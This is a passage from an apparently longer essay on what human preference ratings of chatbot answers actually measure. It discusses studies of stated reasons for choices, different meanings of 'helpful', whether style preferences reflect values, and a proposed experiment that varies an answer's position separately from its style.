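### Asking why people chose an answer

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) later looked for the reasons behind choices on a larger scale, using 18,319 single-turn English conversations from Chatbot Arena. The researchers showed GPT-4o both answers and the user's choice, and asked it to suggest reasons for the choice. GPT-4o then merged the resulting 4,469 differently worded preferences into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of conversations.

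Clarity was a reason for the choice in 48% of conversations, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%. Most choices had two reasons. The labels seem meaningful, since training models on the choices labelled "concise" made their answers 60% shorter.

More than 89% of the 4,469 worded preferences belong to the 21 categories. Vodrahalli and colleagues say that the categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals, but they analysed each choice separately and didn't measure how much one person's preferences differ from another's. People could disagree sharply within a single category, for example if one wants thorough answers and another finds them tiresome.

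The study was also unlikely to find reasons based on values. The researchers asked GPT-4o for the most likely "stylistic" reasons, and about 37% of the conversations concerned engineering, technology or computer science. To check GPT-4o's reasons, they had 50 people look at 20 choices each and select likely reasons from a list. The participants selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" only 8% of the time. The reasons therefore seem plausible to onlookers, but the people who made the choices might have given different ones.

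Yao and colleagues used participants' own words. As part of their work on Re³Culture, a dataset about cultural values, they selected 200 PRISM participants and analysed the comments they had written after conversations about values or controversies. GPT-5.4 labelled 775 comments with any of seven reasons that the participant had given for preferring an answer:

| Reason | Share of comments |
|---|---|
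| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factuality | 29.5% |
| Fluency | 17.4% |
| Diversity of viewpoints | 11.7% |
| Agreement with the participant's values | 11.4% |

The table leaves out creativity and safety. Even in conversations meant to be about values or controversies, only about one comment in nine mentioned agreement with the participant's values.

The researchers also tested whether people mention values more often when the two answers differ more in the values they express. GPT-5.4 listed the principles that each preferred and rejected answer endorsed, and ranked them by importance. The researchers turned each list into a value profile, then divided the pairs of answers into quarters by the distance between their profiles. Participants mentioned their values in 5.7% of comments in the quarter with the most similar profiles, and in 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4% in the successive quarters as the profiles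 became more different.

If each quarter contains about 194 comments, the differences between the last three figures could easily be due to chance. The lower figure for the most similar answers is probably real. It makes sense that people rarely mention values when both answers express the same ones, but beyond that, a bigger contrast didn't make them mention values more.

Yao and colleagues conclude that a person's preference for an answer is not a reliable sign that it matches their values. The comments support this, but the 11.4% may understate how much values matter. Participants wrote the comments in reply to a question about what was good, bad or missing in the conversation. They gave their reasons for choosing their favourite model in a separate set of PRISM ratings. Someone who opposes euthanasia might also describe an answer that agrees with her as "factual" or "helpful" without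 noticing that her view influenced this judgement.

The value profiles describe the answers, not the participants, so the study doesn't show whether people preferred the answer closer to their own values. PRISM's participants each wrote a few sentences about their core beliefs before the conversations. Researchers could compare these statements with the answers each participant chose, although a few sentences may not reveal someone's view of a particular controversy.

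Re³Culture also has examples of people who agree on an answer for different reasons. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wrote that media companies should be accountable for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean's top priority was sharing only verified information, while the Chinese participant's was public safety and social order. They might disagree about whether to publish a true report that could cause a panic.

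### Three meanings of "helpful"

People may also disagree because they understand the question differently. Psychologists call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different groups. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, another version of their paper on preference data, give the example of three annotators judging whether an answer is helpful. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and the third actionable.

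Suppose a user writes that her mother has just been diagnosed with dementia. Answer A explains how the disease progresses, B comforts her, and C lists what to arrange this week. Three annotators are asked which answer is most helpful, and each picks a different one. Yet they may all agree that A is the most informative, B the most comforting and C the most practical. They may even agree that a good chatbot would send B first and then C.

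Annotators may disagree because they understand a word in the question differently. Asking them again wouldn't reveal this, because each has a firm understanding of the word and would make the same choice. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that such a person's responses can reflect a genuine preference, but about a different quality from the one the researchers meant to measure. Personalised models may be appropriate when the disagreement is about values, but researchers should write a clearer question if it is about the word's meaning.

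One way to detect the problem is to analyse differential item functioning. Researchers compare people from different groups who gave the same responses to related questions, and check whether they respond differently to the question under study. This requires several questions about each answer. Suppose two groups judge whether each of many answers is informative, whether it is supportive and whether it is helpful:

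| How people judged the answer | Group 1 calls it helpful | Group 2 calls it helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Informative and supportive | 90% | 90% |
| Informative only | 80% | 35% |
| Supportive only | 35% | 80% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% |

If all four kinds of answer are equally common, each group calls about 54% of answers helpful, so comparing averages would reveal no difference. The middle rows show that Group 1 uses "helpful" mostly to mean informative, while Group 2 uses it mostly to mean supportive.

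This analysis can't show whether the groups define "helpful" differently or care about different things. A person might call a comforting answer helpful because she values comfort. The analysis can also miss differences in interpretation within a group.

Interviews can address both problems. A researcher could ask people to explain in their own words what made an answer helpful, and then which answer they would want if the diagnosis were in their own family. If people who had picked different answers as "most helpful" now pick the same one, they probably disagreed about what "helpful" means. If they still pick different ones, they probably want different things.

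PRISM's slider does not use the word "helpful". Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines for what makes an answer good because they wanted participants to apply their own standards. Participants therefore cannot misread the researchers' criterion, but analysts have to work out which standard each person applied.

### When style is a value question

The evidence so far suggests that much of the disagreement in preference data concerns style, quality or interpretation. One objection is that style and values can't be cleanly separated. Tone, neutrality and refusals can all involve moral or political questions, so a researcher who labels them "style" may overlook disagreement about values.

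Neutrality is a good example. One PRISM participant asked whether immigration should be made more difficult and told the model to reach a definite conclusion and not "sit on the fence". Another complained about biased opinions on the war in Gaza and asked for just a summary of the conflict. Kirk and colleagues mention a similar contrast between participants who want "anti-woke" models that argue and those who favour neutrality. These participants may disagree about what role a machine should play in public debate. The regression, however, shows only that the phrase "I don't hold personal opinions" lowers the score.

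Refusals can also express a moral position. In the example about pets, one answer says that physical punishment is unacceptable and the other implies that some is fine. *Diverging Preferences* classifies this disagreement as one about refusals, but the annotators may have disagreed about how people should treat animals. The paper cites earlier research in which judgements of offensive language varied with people's background and identity.

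Developers who treat such cases as matters of quality can settle them without meaning to. The researchers had a language model judge the MultiPref pairs in which one answer complied, the other refused, and people disagreed about which was better. It chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who relied on this judge would build a more compliant model without considering whether compliance was right.

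The objection is convincing for neutrality and many refusals, but not for every feature of style. A preference for headings over numbered lists in a comparison of hot pots is a matter of taste. The same feature can be a matter of taste in one conversation and a moral question in another. Someone who wants short answers about everything probably just likes brevity. But someone who likes long answers about tax may still want a one-word "no" to "Is it ok to kill?", which a PRISM participant asked, because they might feel that a long survey of viewpoints wrongly suggests the question is open. Researchers should therefore check whether a person's taste in style stays the same across subjects before concluding that it is unrelated to values. CoVal's criteria could help, because they record what people want from an answer to a particular prompt.

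### Changing only the position

Researchers could test the role of values more directly by varying an answer's position separately from its style. For example, they could write one answer in favour of legalising assisted dying and one against it, each in a blunt and a warm version. All four would have the same length, structure, number of reasons and degree of certainty. Participants would state their own view in a separate session, so that it wasn't fresh in their minds when they chose between answers.

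If values drive people's choices, supporters and opponents of legalisation should choose differently between two blunt answers, one for it and one against. Their views clearly matter if 80% of supporters but only 25% of opponents choose the answer in favour. If the figures are 55% and 52%, their views have little influence, and a better-written argument or random choice may explain most of the results.

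The same answers can show whether style and position have separate effects. Take a supporter who prefers blunt answers. Suppose that under the Bradley-Terry model, her preferred position adds 1.5 to an answer's score and her preferred style adds 0.5. If these effects simply add up, her choices should look like this:

| First answer | Second answer | Difference in score | Chance of choosing the first |
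|---|---|---|---|
| In favour, blunt | Against, blunt | 1.5 | 82% |
| In favour, blunt | In favour, warm | 0.5 | 62% |
| In favour, warm | Against, blunt | 1.0 | 73% |

The last comparison makes her choose between the position she prefers and the style she prefers. If people like her pick the warm answer in favour of assisted dying about 73% of the time, researchers can treat position and style as separate. If the figure is only 55%, the two effects can't simply be added together. For example, warmth may seem more out of place in an argument for assisted dying than in one against it. That result would support the objection that style and values are hard to separate.

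The study would need several questions and several versions of each answer, so that the result wouldn't depend on one unusually good argument. People who hold each position should also check that the answers represent it fairly and are equally well written. Zhang, Milli and colleagues hand-picked contrasting answers for their five-country survey, but answers chosen for a clear contrast in values may also differ in tone.

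Writers should include a third position, an answer that declines to take a side. They can match its length and tone to the others, but they can't make it as certain about whether assisted dying should be legal. People who think a chatbot should stay neutral on such questions prefer that lack of certainty.
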